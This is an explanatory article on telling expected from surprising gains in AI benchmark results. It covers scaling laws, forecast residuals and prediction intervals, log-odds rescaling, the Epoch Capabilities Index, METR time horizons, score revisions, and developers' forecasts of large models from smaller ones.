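# Separating Expected from Surprising Gains in AI Benchmark Results

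## What makes a benchmark result expected or surprising

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. MMLU, for example, is a widely used set of multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects. A model's score is the percentage of questions it answers correctly, and random guessing earns about 25%. A score higher than any earlier model's is a record, or the "state of the art".

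The size of a gain depends on what one compares it with. Tier 4 is the hardest group of problems in FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems. In 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 88% on tier 4, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had reached about 75%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had scored below 10% in early 2026. The gain was therefore 13 points over GPT-5.5 and nearly 80 over Opus 4.5. Neither figure measures how much of the gain anyone could have predicted, which requires a forecast based on what people knew before the result came out.

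### Compute, loss and the scaling law

The most reliable forecasts in this field start from the resources that go into a model. One of these is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations performed in training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimated it at about six operations per parameter for each training token. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words and word fragments of the training text. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens therefore takes roughly 6 × 10²³ FLOP.

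A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text. Its loss is its average error on those predictions, which is higher when the model gave a lower probability to the token that came next. Training reduces the loss, and more compute reduces it further.

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates compute, model size or data to loss or to a benchmark score. The simplest is a power law:

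L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

L(C) is the loss of a model trained with compute C. L∞ is the floor that no amount of compute can remove, because text is never perfectly predictable. A sets the size of the loss above that floor, and the exponent α sets how fast it shrinks as compute grows. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) explains that a tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss above the floor by 10^(−α).

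Kaplan and colleagues fitted a version with no floor and found an exponent of about 0.05 for compute. With that value, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss would take about a million times the compute. The gains are small, but the trends were very regular across more than six orders of magnitude. A developer can therefore fit the curve to several cheap models and predict the loss of an expensive one before paying to train it.

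The accuracy of these predictions depends on the formula and on how far beyond the smaller runs the developer extrapolates. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the best-known formula, from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla project, and found that it predicted the loss of larger runs poorly and that its errors grew with the gap in compute. *Skaling* (2026) used a different formula to predict the loss of 112 high-compute training runs from runs that used less compute. Its average error was 0.6%, about a quarter of the Chinchilla formula's error on the same runs.

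### Predictable loss, unpredictable abilities

But people use language models to add numbers, write programs or answer questions about law, and a good forecast of loss may leave those abilities uncertain. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) first framed the problem this way in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*. They argued that loss on a broad body of text improves predictably with scale, and tends to go along with better average performance across many tasks, while specific abilities "can't be predicted ahead of time".

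A model's performance on one task can change quickly while its overall performance changes smoothly, because any one task is a tiny part of everything the model can produce. Ganguli and colleagues compared this to the weather, where a single day is harder to predict than a seasonal average.

A clear example is three-digit addition in OpenAI's GPT-3 family. Models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got the sum right less than 1% of the time. Accuracy was 8% at 13 billion parameters and 80% at 175 billion. Someone who had seen only the smaller models' results would have had little reason to expect 80%. DeepMind's Gopher showed a similar jump on MMLU. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, close to guessing, while the full 280-billion-parameter version reached 60%. Researchers call it emergence when an ability is absent in smaller models and appears abruptly in larger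 ones.

Ganguli and colleagues also pointed out that users can give these models almost any input, so whole areas of competence may stay unknown until somebody happens to try them. Better curve-fitting cannot solve this problem, because forecasting a benchmark score requires an existing benchmark.

### Measuring the departure from a forecast

Calling a result surprising makes sense only relative to some expectation. The relation is simple arithmetic:

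result = baseline forecast + residual

The baseline forecast is a prediction of the benchmark result made only from information available beforehand. The residual is the actual result minus the forecast, and it can be positive or negative. A score well below the forecast is as surprising as one well above it, even if it attracts less attention.

Statisticians usually keep "residual" for the gap between a fitted curve and the data used to fit it, and call the gap between a forecast and a later observation a "forecast error". The residual of a benchmark result is therefore a forecast error. "Error" here means "the unpredictable part of an observation", not a mistake, as Hyndman and Athanasopoulos write in *Evaluating forecast accuracy*, a section of their forecasting textbook. Chatfield (1998) adds in *Prediction Intervals* that forecasters must always specify when they made a forecast and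 how far ahead it looked. Without those two facts, a writer can make the same score look expected or surprising after the event.

Judging a residual requires a prediction interval as well as a predicted number, because some forecasts are much more precise than others. The interval is the range in which a new result should fall with a stated probability, if the forecasting model is right. It is usually the forecast plus or minus a multiple of the forecast's standard error, the typical size of its errors. If the errors are normally distributed, the multiple is 1.28 for an 80% interval and 1.96 for a 95% one.

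Suppose a benchmark's record score was 52% six months ago and has been rising by 1.5 percentage points a month. Extending the trend gives a forecast of 61% for today. If forecasts of this kind have a standard error of 4 points, the 95% prediction interval runs from about 53% to 69%. The table shows the residuals for two new models, one that scores 70% and one that scores 55%.

| Unit of surprise | Calculation | Model scores 70% | Model scores 55% |
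|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | score − 61 | +9 | −6 |
| Standard errors | points ÷ 4 | +2.25 | −1.5 |
| Months | points ÷ 1.5 | 6 months ahead of trend | 4 months behind trend |

Points are the easiest unit to read, but standard errors show whether a 9-point gap is large for this benchmark. Here the gap is 2.25 standard errors, so the score of 70% lies outside the forecast's 95% interval. If the standard error had been 8 points instead of 4, the same score would have fallen inside even the 80% interval.

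Expressing the residual in months gives an amount of time, which is often what a planner needs to know. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) used years in the same way to study the history of technology. In its example, a quantity stands at 600 units and grows by 2 units a year, and five years later a new invention takes it to 800. That is 100 years of progress in five years, so the invention came 95 years early. But a residual measured in time depends heavily on the slope. On a benchmark that gains only half a point a month, a 9-point residual would equal a year and a half.

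Chatfield found that prediction intervals tend to be too narrow because forecasters calculate them as though their model were correct and conditions would not change. A result just outside a 95% interval is therefore weaker evidence of something unusual than it would be if the interval were accurate.

### One result, several forecasts

An extended trend is only one possible baseline. There are four main kinds:

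- **Smaller versions of the model.** A developer trains cheaper models by the same method and extrapolates from their results to the full-sized one.
- **Other developers' models.** An outsider relates published scores to training compute across many models, as Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, did with several thousand of them.
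- **The trend over time.** An analyst extends the record of past scores into the future, using either one benchmark or a capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one number per model.
- **Human forecasts.** People state in advance what score they expect, drawing on any evidence they like.

Whether a result is surprising can depend on which of these predictions is used. Take the score of 70% on the invented benchmark again, and suppose the developer had tested smaller versions and predicted 69%, with a standard error of 2 points. The developer's residual is 1 point, or half a standard error, so the result is not surprising to them. An outsider who has only the public scores and their trend sees a residual of 9 points, or 2.25 standard errors. A panel of forecasters who had heard about the developer's new computing cluster might have predicted 65%, with a standard error of 5 points.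 The score is one standard error above their prediction, a mild surprise at most.

The release of GPT-4 in 2023 came close to this situation, although the known forecasts are for different benchmarks. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company predicted GPT-4's success rates on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI sorted the problems into groups by difficulty and registered its predictions before training ended. The predictions were accurate for most of the problems, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. This is limited evidence against the claim that specific abilities cannot be predicted, because OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and noted that some other abilities remained hard to predict.

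Outsiders had much less to go on, since OpenAI published neither the model's size nor its training compute. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, 11 points above the previous record of 75.2%. Some people had expected a large gain. In July 2022, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt published a probability distribution for the best MMLU score by the end of June 2023. Steinhardt reported in *AI forecasting two years in* that GPT-4's score fell at the 66th percentile of that distribution, which means he had given about a one-in-three chance to a higher score.

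Whether a result is surprising can depend on which facts the forecast uses. Chinchilla, DeepMind's model from 2022, used the same training compute as the older Gopher, so a forecast based on compute alone would have given the two models the same score. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, more than 7 points above Gopher. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) had trained over 400 smaller models and concluded that developers were making their models too large and training them on too little text. They gave Chinchilla a quarter of Gopher's parameters and more than four times the data, so they had reason to expect a higher score. Their formula predicted loss, not MMLU scores, so they could not have used it to calculate the exact gain.

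The choice of baseline also matters within a single kind of forecast. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that two straight lines fitted three of its four measures of progress best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and have been public since September 2024. The line for reasoning models rose roughly two to three times as fast. An analyst who kept extending the line for ordinary models would have kept being surprised by reasoning models long after the new trend was visible.

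### Surprising, impressive and sudden

An impressive result is good by some absolute standard, such as solving problems that defeat most mathematicians, but it may still be what people expected. During 2025 the best score on FrontierMath rose from 2%, or from 24% if one counts OpenAI's o3 model, to 40.7%. The median prediction in a survey taken beforehand was 40%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The same forecasters underestimated the result on Cybench, a benchmark of hacking exercises, by 20 points, so progress in cybersecurity surprised them and progress in mathematics did not.

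A sudden result breaks with the earlier pace of progress. AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012, is famous for changing the direction of AI research. Yet AI Impacts found that its error rate was less than ten years ahead of the trend from the previous two years of the contest. That is a short record for drawing a trend, and ten years is a high threshold in a field that moves this quickly, so AlexNet may well have been sudden by a different standard.

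When the baseline is the trend over time, sudden results are the surprising ones. With any other baseline, a result can be sudden or surprising without being both. For example, if a developer uses a hundred times more compute for its next model, the model may score far above earlier public results but close to the developer's own forecast. If forecasters instead expect a large gain and the score barely changes, the result is neither impressive nor sudden, but its residual (the gap between the actual and predicted scores) may be the largest of the year.

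## Choosing a scale and assembling the history of results

A forecast requires earlier results on a scale where equal steps mean roughly the same thing. The percentage scores that developers publish rarely meet this requirement, so analysts usually convert them before fitting a trend.

### Why raw percentages mislead

Many benchmarks have a floor above zero, such as the 25% that random guessing earns on MMLU's four-option questions. Many also have a ceiling below 100%, because some of their questions are faulty, for example with a wrong answer in the key. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, point out both limits. An analyst who knows them can rescale the score:

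adjusted score = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A benchmark with four options per question has a floor of 25%, the score expected from random guessing. If 5% of the questions are faulty, the ceiling is about 95%, and a raw score of 60% becomes (60 − 25) / (95 − 25), or 50%. The ceiling is often a guess, because the number of faulty questions is unknown until someone checks them.

Scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve between the floor and the ceiling. A very weak model and a slightly better one both fail almost every task, so their scores look the same. Scores climb quickly once a model's ability is close to the benchmark's difficulty, then flatten near the top. Epoch AI notes that models improve so fast that they spend little time in the middle of the curve, where scores are informative. Extrapolating percentages in a straight line will therefore eventually fail. For example, a record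 of 52% that gains 1.5 points a month would pass 100% after 32 months.

### Log-odds

A common remedy is to convert scores to log-odds. The odds are the share of tasks a model gets right divided by the share it gets wrong, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. For a score p, written as a fraction:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

A score of 50% has log-odds of 0. Higher scores have positive log-odds and lower scores have negative ones. The table compares two gains of ten percentage points.

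| Gain | Errors per 100 tasks | Odds | Log-odds | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 60% | 50 to 40 | 1 to 1.5 | 0 to 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 88% to 98% | 12 to 2 | 7.3 to 49 | 1.99 to 3.89 | 1.90 |

The second gain is more than four times as large in log-odds, because it eliminates five-sixths of the model's remaining errors, while the first eliminates a fifth. On FrontierMath's tier 4, Claude Fable 5 scores about 88% and GPT-5.5 about 75%, a lead of 13 points, or 0.89 in log-odds. That lead is only three points larger than the gain from 50% to 60%, but more than twice as large in log-odds.

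Log-odds also magnify small errors near the limits. On a benchmark with 100 tasks, one more correct answer can move a model from 97% to 98%. That raises its log-odds by 0.42, about as much as a rise from 50% to 60%. A mistake in the assumed ceiling can also have a large effect. On a four-option benchmark, a raw score of 94% has adjusted log-odds of 2.44 if the ceiling is 100%, but 4.23 if the ceiling is 95%. A perfect score has no finite log-odds. Analysts should therefore give little weight to differences between scores that are close to the top or bottom.

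### How a capability index works

Log-odds straighten the curve, but they cannot make a benchmark last longer. Two models released a few years apart may have no informative benchmark in common. A capability index gets around this by linking many benchmarks together. Ho and colleagues built one such index, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same formula:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

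C_m is the ability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the benchmark's slope. The logistic function σ converts log-odds into a score between 0 and 1, so a model's log-odds on a benchmark equal the slope times the gap between ability and difficulty. When ability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The formula comes from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had taken different exams.

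The slope determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates this with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the ECI scale.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
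| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

A ten-point improvement in general ability adds 20 percentage points to a model's score on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI. Someone who looked only at ARC-AGI might mistake an ordinary improvement in general ability for an unusually large one.

Models tested on several benchmarks provide the links between them. Suppose an old model was tested only on an easy benchmark and a new model only on a hard one, and both scored 50%. These scores alone do not show which model is better. Suppose also that a third model scored 88% on the easy benchmark and 12% on the hard one. If both slopes are 1, the third model's ability is 2 units above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 2 units below the hard one's. The hard benchmark is therefore 4 units more difficult, and the new model is 4 units more capable than the old one.

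Nobody knows the slopes in advance, so a computer has to estimate them together with the abilities and difficulties. Ho and colleagues did this with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, because those models provide few links. They then chose the values that minimized the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. The fit was good on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, where the average R² was 0.81 (1 would be a perfect fit).

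Difficulty estimates are least reliable for the newest and hardest benchmarks. If every model scores near zero, we cannot tell from the data whether a benchmark is hard or extremely hard. Ho and colleagues think their fit probably overstates the difficulty of such benchmarks.

The scores also don't determine the zero or the unit of the scale. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty changes none of the predicted scores, because the gaps between them stay the same. Doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every slope also leaves the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues fixed both the zero and the unit by giving WinoGrande, an older benchmark of commonsense language puzzles, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On their scale, GPT-4 had an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 had 2.65.

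Epoch AI instead anchors the ECI to two models, setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. Only differences between scores are meaningful. According to Epoch AI, a ten-point jump should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. The scores do not show that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, since a different pair of anchors would give a different percentage.

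### The time horizon

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses a scale with a more familiar unit, time. It records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then tests AI models on the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing. The time horizon measures task difficulty, and the model may work much faster or slower than a person.

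The calculation uses a logistic curve again:

probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon and β is the slope. A model with a time horizon of two hours and a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length has a 50% chance of success on two-hour tasks, 65% on one-hour tasks and 23% on eight-hour tasks. In this formula, the logarithm of the horizon represents ability and the logarithm of the human time represents difficulty. The main difference from the ECI is that METR gets the difficulty of a task by timing people, without using the models' scores.

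Graphs of the time horizon usually use a logarithmic axis because the horizon has grown exponentially. On a linear axis, a rise from 8 to 16 hours takes up as much room as the entire rise from zero to 8. A logarithmic axis gives every doubling the same height, so steady doubling forms a straight line that an analyst can extend.

The logarithm of the time horizon also rises roughly linearly with scores on capability indexes. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line between their ability scores and the log time horizon, using about 60% of the models for which METR had data, and checked it on the rest. The R² was 0.85. One unit of ability on their scale corresponded to a time horizon about 40 times as long. Epoch AI reported that, when the ECI launched, a doubling of the time horizon corresponded to roughly five ECI points.

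Although the time horizon uses a familiar unit, it still depends on statistical assumptions. Alexander Barry, a statistician who worked with METR and now leads Epoch AI's work on the ECI, wrote in *Joining Epoch AI and linkpost* that the statistical model behind the time horizon increasingly affects its results. One likely reason is that the best AI models now complete most of the shorter tasks, so the estimate depends heavily on a small number of long ones.

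### Deciding which results belong in the series

After choosing a scale, the analyst has to decide which results to put on it. Epoch AI's September 2026 analysis of the ECI used only models that set a record on release, and dated each by its release. Other choices are reasonable and can change how surprising a new model looks.

A series of records includes only models that beat the previous best, so it leaves out disappointing ones. Epoch AI lists about 20 models released between Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and mid-August, and none of them set a record. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 161.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 161.6, against 162.5 for Fable 5. Counting results below the forecast as well as those above it requires a separate list of such models.

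It can even be uncertain whether a model set a record. GPT-5 Pro entered Epoch AI's series with a score of 150.3, just above GPT-5's 150.0, but its 90% interval ran from 148.9 to 152.5. Scores that are too high by chance are also more likely to become records, so record scores tend to be slightly above the models' true abilities.

Some analysts use the best score available on each day instead of one point per record. This daily series stays flat between records and jumps when a model sets a new one. It rose from 150.3 on 17 November 2025 to 153.1 the next day, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro. The daily series suits a question such as "What will the best score be on 31 December?", because the answer depends on whether a new model comes out in time. One point per record is better for a question about how capable the next record model will be.

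The analyst also has to choose a date for each model. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, but Epoch AI's table dates the model to its release on 16 April 2025. At the recent pace of about 14 ECI points a year, those four months correspond to nearly five points. The release date is usually better than the test date, because researchers often test old models long after release, and using the test dates would make recent progress look slower than it was. To judge a forecast, however, the analyst also has to record when each score became public, because a forecaster cannot use unpublished scores.

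The choice of configuration can matter even more. Developers often sell several versions of a model that use different amounts of computation for each answer, and testers can also vary the prompts and tools. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro on the same day in April 2026, and their scores in Epoch AI's table are 158.7 and 161.7. Claude Fable 5 raised the record by 0.8 points if the series includes the Pro version, or by 3.8 points if the analyst leaves out all Pro versions. Either rule can be fair if the analyst chooses it before seeing the new result and applies it to every model.

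The source of the scores should be equally consistent. Developers may report only the benchmarks on which their model does well. Epoch AI tries to limit this bias by running its own tests and collecting scores from independent leaderboards, which publish both good and bad results.

### Score vintages

A capability index changes after publication. Epoch AI estimates all model abilities and benchmark difficulties together, so adding a model or benchmark can shift the scores of older models even when there are no new data for them. Each published version of the scores is a vintage, the term economists use for successive versions of official statistics.

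The revisions can be as large as the gaps between leading models. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at the top of the ECI with a score of 166. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Astra's score was 169 by 11 November 2026 and that Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174. The gain over Astra was 5 points. Subtracting Astra's older score would give 8 points, 3 of them due to the revision.

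Vintages also create a problem for back-tests, which check a forecasting method by hiding later results and trying to predict them. Suppose an analyst wants to know how well a straight line would have predicted the ECI from September 2024 onwards. Today's estimates for 2024 models draw on benchmarks and results that did not exist then, so a line fitted to them uses later information even if the analyst removes every model released after the cutoff. A fair test uses the scores as they stood in September 2024, or refits the whole index using only the data available then. Epoch AI states that its September 2026 analysis used data from 1 September and has published those data, which makes later checks of this kind possible.

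The forecast must also specify which vintage of the scores will settle it. The Manifold prediction market *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* uses the official scores at the end of the year, even if Epoch AI has changed its method or its set of benchmarks. If the meaning of the scores has changed, the person who settles the market may adjust them or declare the question ambiguous.

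Álvarez and Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, moved the index to a Bayesian method on 4 November. The old method searched for the single set of abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fitted the scores, and Epoch AI estimated the uncertainty by refitting the index to hundreds of resampled versions of the data. The Bayesian method calculates how probable each set of values is, given the scores. A model's ECI is now the mean of its probability distribution, and its 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

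The new method also allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no intervals because Epoch AI fixes their scores by definition. Any other model's interval is for its position relative to those two. A model now needs at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90% after adjustment to enter the index, since scores near the limits are weak evidence of its ability.

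The change moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average, according to Bogaart and colleagues. The larger benefit is that Epoch AI can now compare two models directly. In the September data, the intervals for Claude Fable 5 (159.3 to 165.8) and GPT-5.5 Pro (159.0 to 164.9) overlap so much that they do not show how likely it is that one model is better than the other. With the Bayesian method, Epoch AI gives GPT-6 Astra a 72% probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1.

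The new method cannot handle a score of exactly 100%, so Epoch AI replaces it with 99.9%. The log-odds of 99.9% are 6.9, while those of 99% are 4.6, and the choice between them is a matter of convention. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, criticised the new index for depending on this choice.

### Does general capability have a unit?

A deeper objection to all of these scales is that nobody has found a unit of general capability that stays the same size across the scale, as a degree Celsius does on a thermometer. The size of an ECI point depends on the assumption that every benchmark follows a logistic curve. Under that assumption, a rise from 50% to 73% represents almost the same gain in ability as a rise from 88% to 95% on the same benchmark. A curve with a different shape might fit the data about as well and rank the models in almost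 the same order, but it would change the distances between them.

The choice of scale matters most for claims that progress is accelerating. Suppose the ECI rises by 5 points every four months, and each 5-point rise doubles the time horizon. If the time horizon starts at one hour, it reaches two hours after four months, four hours after eight months, and eight hours after a year. Progress would look like it is accelerating when measured by time horizon, even though the same models' ECI rises at a constant rate.

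The choice of benchmarks could also distort the scale. Researchers design new benchmarks to separate the models available at the time, and many recent ones test mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models are good at. Some of the apparent acceleration since 2024 may therefore come from a change in the tests. METR's time horizon could be distorted in a similar way, because its short and long tasks come from different collections. If so, the agreement between the two scales is weaker evidence of a real acceleration than it seems.

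A single number also hides differences between skills. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their index predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which requires models to interpret images. Epoch AI now publishes separate indexes for some subjects. Lee reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. So a new record in the general index may reflect a large gain in one subject.

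One alternative is to estimate several abilities for each model. In 2026, researchers fitted a four-axis version of the ECI's formula, with separate axes for abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, long practical tasks, and older question-answering benchmarks. It predicted scores left out of the fit better than a single-axis version did. But it needs far more data than exist, since only about 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark had a score. The researchers had to add assumptions, for example that each new model in a family tends to improve on the one before. Even with these assumptions, four of their ten runs differed on where groups of human test-takers ranked relative to the models.

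The best practical reply to the objection is to convert the forecast back into benchmark scores. A predicted ECI of 150 means an expected score of 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. If someone stretches the ECI scale and changes the formula to match, those percentages stay the same. An analyst can compare them with the actual scores without deciding how much capability an ECI point represents.

The scale still affects how the analyst extends the past. Suppose a benchmark's record has gone from 50% to 60% in six months. A straight line in percentages predicts 100% two years later, while a straight line in log-odds predicts 88%. Both lines fit the two results perfectly, so the analyst needs a longer history or a back-test to tell which is the better guide. Until then, it makes sense to forecast on several scales. A score of 95% would be above the log-odds forecast but below the percentage forecast,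 so whether it counts as a positive surprise would depend on the scale.

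## Predicting a new model from smaller versions of itself

Developers can make the best-informed forecasts of a new model's scores, because they first train small versions with the same architecture, data and training method, which leaves mainly the effect of scale to predict. They make these forecasts mostly because a large training run is too expensive to repeat, and they have to choose the model's size and data before it starts.

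### From compute to loss to accuracy

The usual method predicts the large model's loss and then converts that loss into a benchmark score. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) used it to predict the scores of two models from the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2 family, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained a "ladder" of 16 small models with the same architecture and data mix as the large ones. The small models came in four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, each trained on four amounts of text, from 20 to 200 tokens per parameter. Training all 16 took less than 1% of the compute used for the two large models.

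They then fitted a formula for the loss:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that remains however large N and D become, and the other four constants set how quickly the loss falls as they grow. This formula comes from the Chinchilla project. It has separate terms for model size and data, so it can also predict the loss of models that are small for the amount of text used to train them. Many developers now train such models because they are cheaper to run.

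L usually means the loss on general text, but Bhagia and colleagues used the loss on the benchmark itself. This "task loss" measures how low a probability the model assigns to the correct answer to each question. It is useful because it can show improvement in a weak model even when the benchmark score doesn't change. The probability of the correct answer may double and still be lower than that of a wrong answer.

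A second formula converts the loss into accuracy. It is an S-shaped curve, which can be written as:

accuracy = b + a / (1 + e^(k × (L − L₀)))

Here b is the score from random guessing, and a is the distance from b to the top of the curve. L₀ is the loss at which accuracy is halfway up, and k sets the steepness. Bhagia and colleagues fitted this curve to about 1,400 checkpoints, copies of the ladder models saved during training. To forecast the large model's accuracy, they put its size and amount of training data into the loss formula, then put the resulting loss into the accuracy formula.

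### How a small error in loss becomes a large error in accuracy

The weakness of this method is that the accuracy curve can magnify an error in the predicted loss. The table shows the effect of predicting a loss 5% too high on an invented four-option benchmark with b = 25%, a = 75%, L₀ = 1 and k = 8.

| Predicted loss | Predicted accuracy | Actual loss | Actual accuracy | Error in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
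| 1.50 | 26.3% | 1.425 | 27.4% | 1.1 points |
| 1.00 | 62.5% | 0.95 | 69.9% | 7.4 points |
| 0.60 | 97.1% | 0.57 | 97.7% | 0.6 points |

The error is about seven times as large in the middle of the curve as near the bottom, and the middle is where scores are most informative. Even a 1% error in the loss would move a score there by 1.5 points.

Forecasts of general loss can be accurate to within 1%. *Predict before you train* (2026) reports that accuracy for five larger models of particle collisions, which used up to 113 times as much compute as any model used to fit its scaling law. The loss on a single benchmark is harder to predict. Bhagia and colleagues' forecasts of this loss were off by an average of 5.2% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 6.6% for the 13-billion-parameter one.

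The accuracy curve can also be wrong. When Bhagia and colleagues put the large models' actual losses into it, the predicted accuracies were still off by about 3.6% of their value on average. This error sometimes cancels the error in the predicted loss and sometimes adds to it. On ARC-Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions, the predicted loss was too high and the curve gave too low an accuracy for any given loss, so the final forecast for the 13-billion-parameter model was 11 points too low.

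### The GPT-4 and Llama 3 forecasts

Developers of leading models have published a few forecasts of this kind, the best known being OpenAI's for GPT-4, published in 2023. Besides the coding scores, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on the company's internal code, which was not in the training data. It made the prediction shortly after training began, using models with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute and without looking at partial results. The predicted loss was very close to the actual loss.

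For the coding problems OpenAI skipped the loss and fitted success rates directly to compute:

−average of ln(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

The pass rate is the share of a model's attempts that solve a given problem. On a logarithmic scale, a rise from 1% to 2% counts as much as a rise from 40% to 80%, since both are doublings. This makes results from small models useful even when those models rarely succeed. But zero has no logarithm, so OpenAI could only include problems that every model had solved at least once in many attempts. The formula therefore cannot forecast performance on tasks that small models always fail.

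OpenAI's graph of the result covers one of six difficulty groups and shows average log pass rates, so a reader cannot convert it into a forecast of GPT-4's overall HumanEval score, which was 67%.

Meta gave more detail about its method in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). It trained small models with between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOP to plan a flagship model with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 3,800 times the compute of the largest of these runs. From the small runs, Meta calculated that the best use of its compute would be a model with 402 billion parameters trained on 16.55 trillion tokens. It settled on 405 billion parameters.

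Meta also predicted the flagship's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, first using compute to predict the probability of the correct answer, then using that probability to predict accuracy. The forecast was only slightly too low, which is impressive for such a large extrapolation, but two things probably made it easier. First, Meta included its older Llama 2 models when fitting the accuracy curve. They were trained on different data, but they were much stronger than the small models and so provided evidence about the upper part of the curve. Second, ARC-Challenge was becoming easy for the best models, and GPT-4 had already scored 96.3% on it. Near the top of the curve, even a sizeable error in the predicted probability has little effect on accuracy.

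ARC-Challenge is also the only benchmark for which Meta showed a forecast, and one success is weak evidence of how often the method works.

### Averages are easier to predict than single benchmarks

Researchers outside the largest companies have since tested the method on many benchmarks at once. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, trained 104 models on three collections of text. They predicted the average error rate of a 6.9-billion-parameter model over 17 benchmarks from experiments that used a twentieth of its compute. For the three collections, the predictions were off by 0.05%, 0.14% and 2.94% of the actual error rate.

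Predictions for single benchmarks were much worse. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, the predicted error rates were off by 26%, 80% and 82% of the actual rates. An average is easier to predict because a model may do better than expected on one benchmark and worse on another.

Even the forecast of the average depended heavily on one training run. When Gadre and colleagues removed the largest model from the accuracy fit, the error of their best forecast rose from 0.05% to 10.6%. Loss took much less compute to predict than accuracy, and they could forecast it to within 0.7% from experiments that used 300 times less compute than the target model.

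Bhagia and colleagues made a separate forecast for each of eight benchmarks. The table shows the results for the 13-billion-parameter model.

| Benchmark | Predicted | Actual | Residual (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 51.3% | 51.6% | +0.3 |
| PIQA | 82.1% | 83.0% | +0.9 |
| Social IQa | 59.9% | 61.6% | +1.7 |
| HellaSwag | 85.3% | 83.2% | −2.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | 77.6% | 74.1% | −3.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.9% | 48.6% | +3.7 |
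| ARC-Easy | 77.2% | 87.2% | +10.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 52.7% | 63.8% | +11.1 |

The forecasts for the first four benchmarks were within about 2 points of the actual scores. On the other four, the average error over both large models was 6.9 points. Scores on those four also varied more between neighbouring checkpoints of the same model, so part of the error is unpredictable noise.

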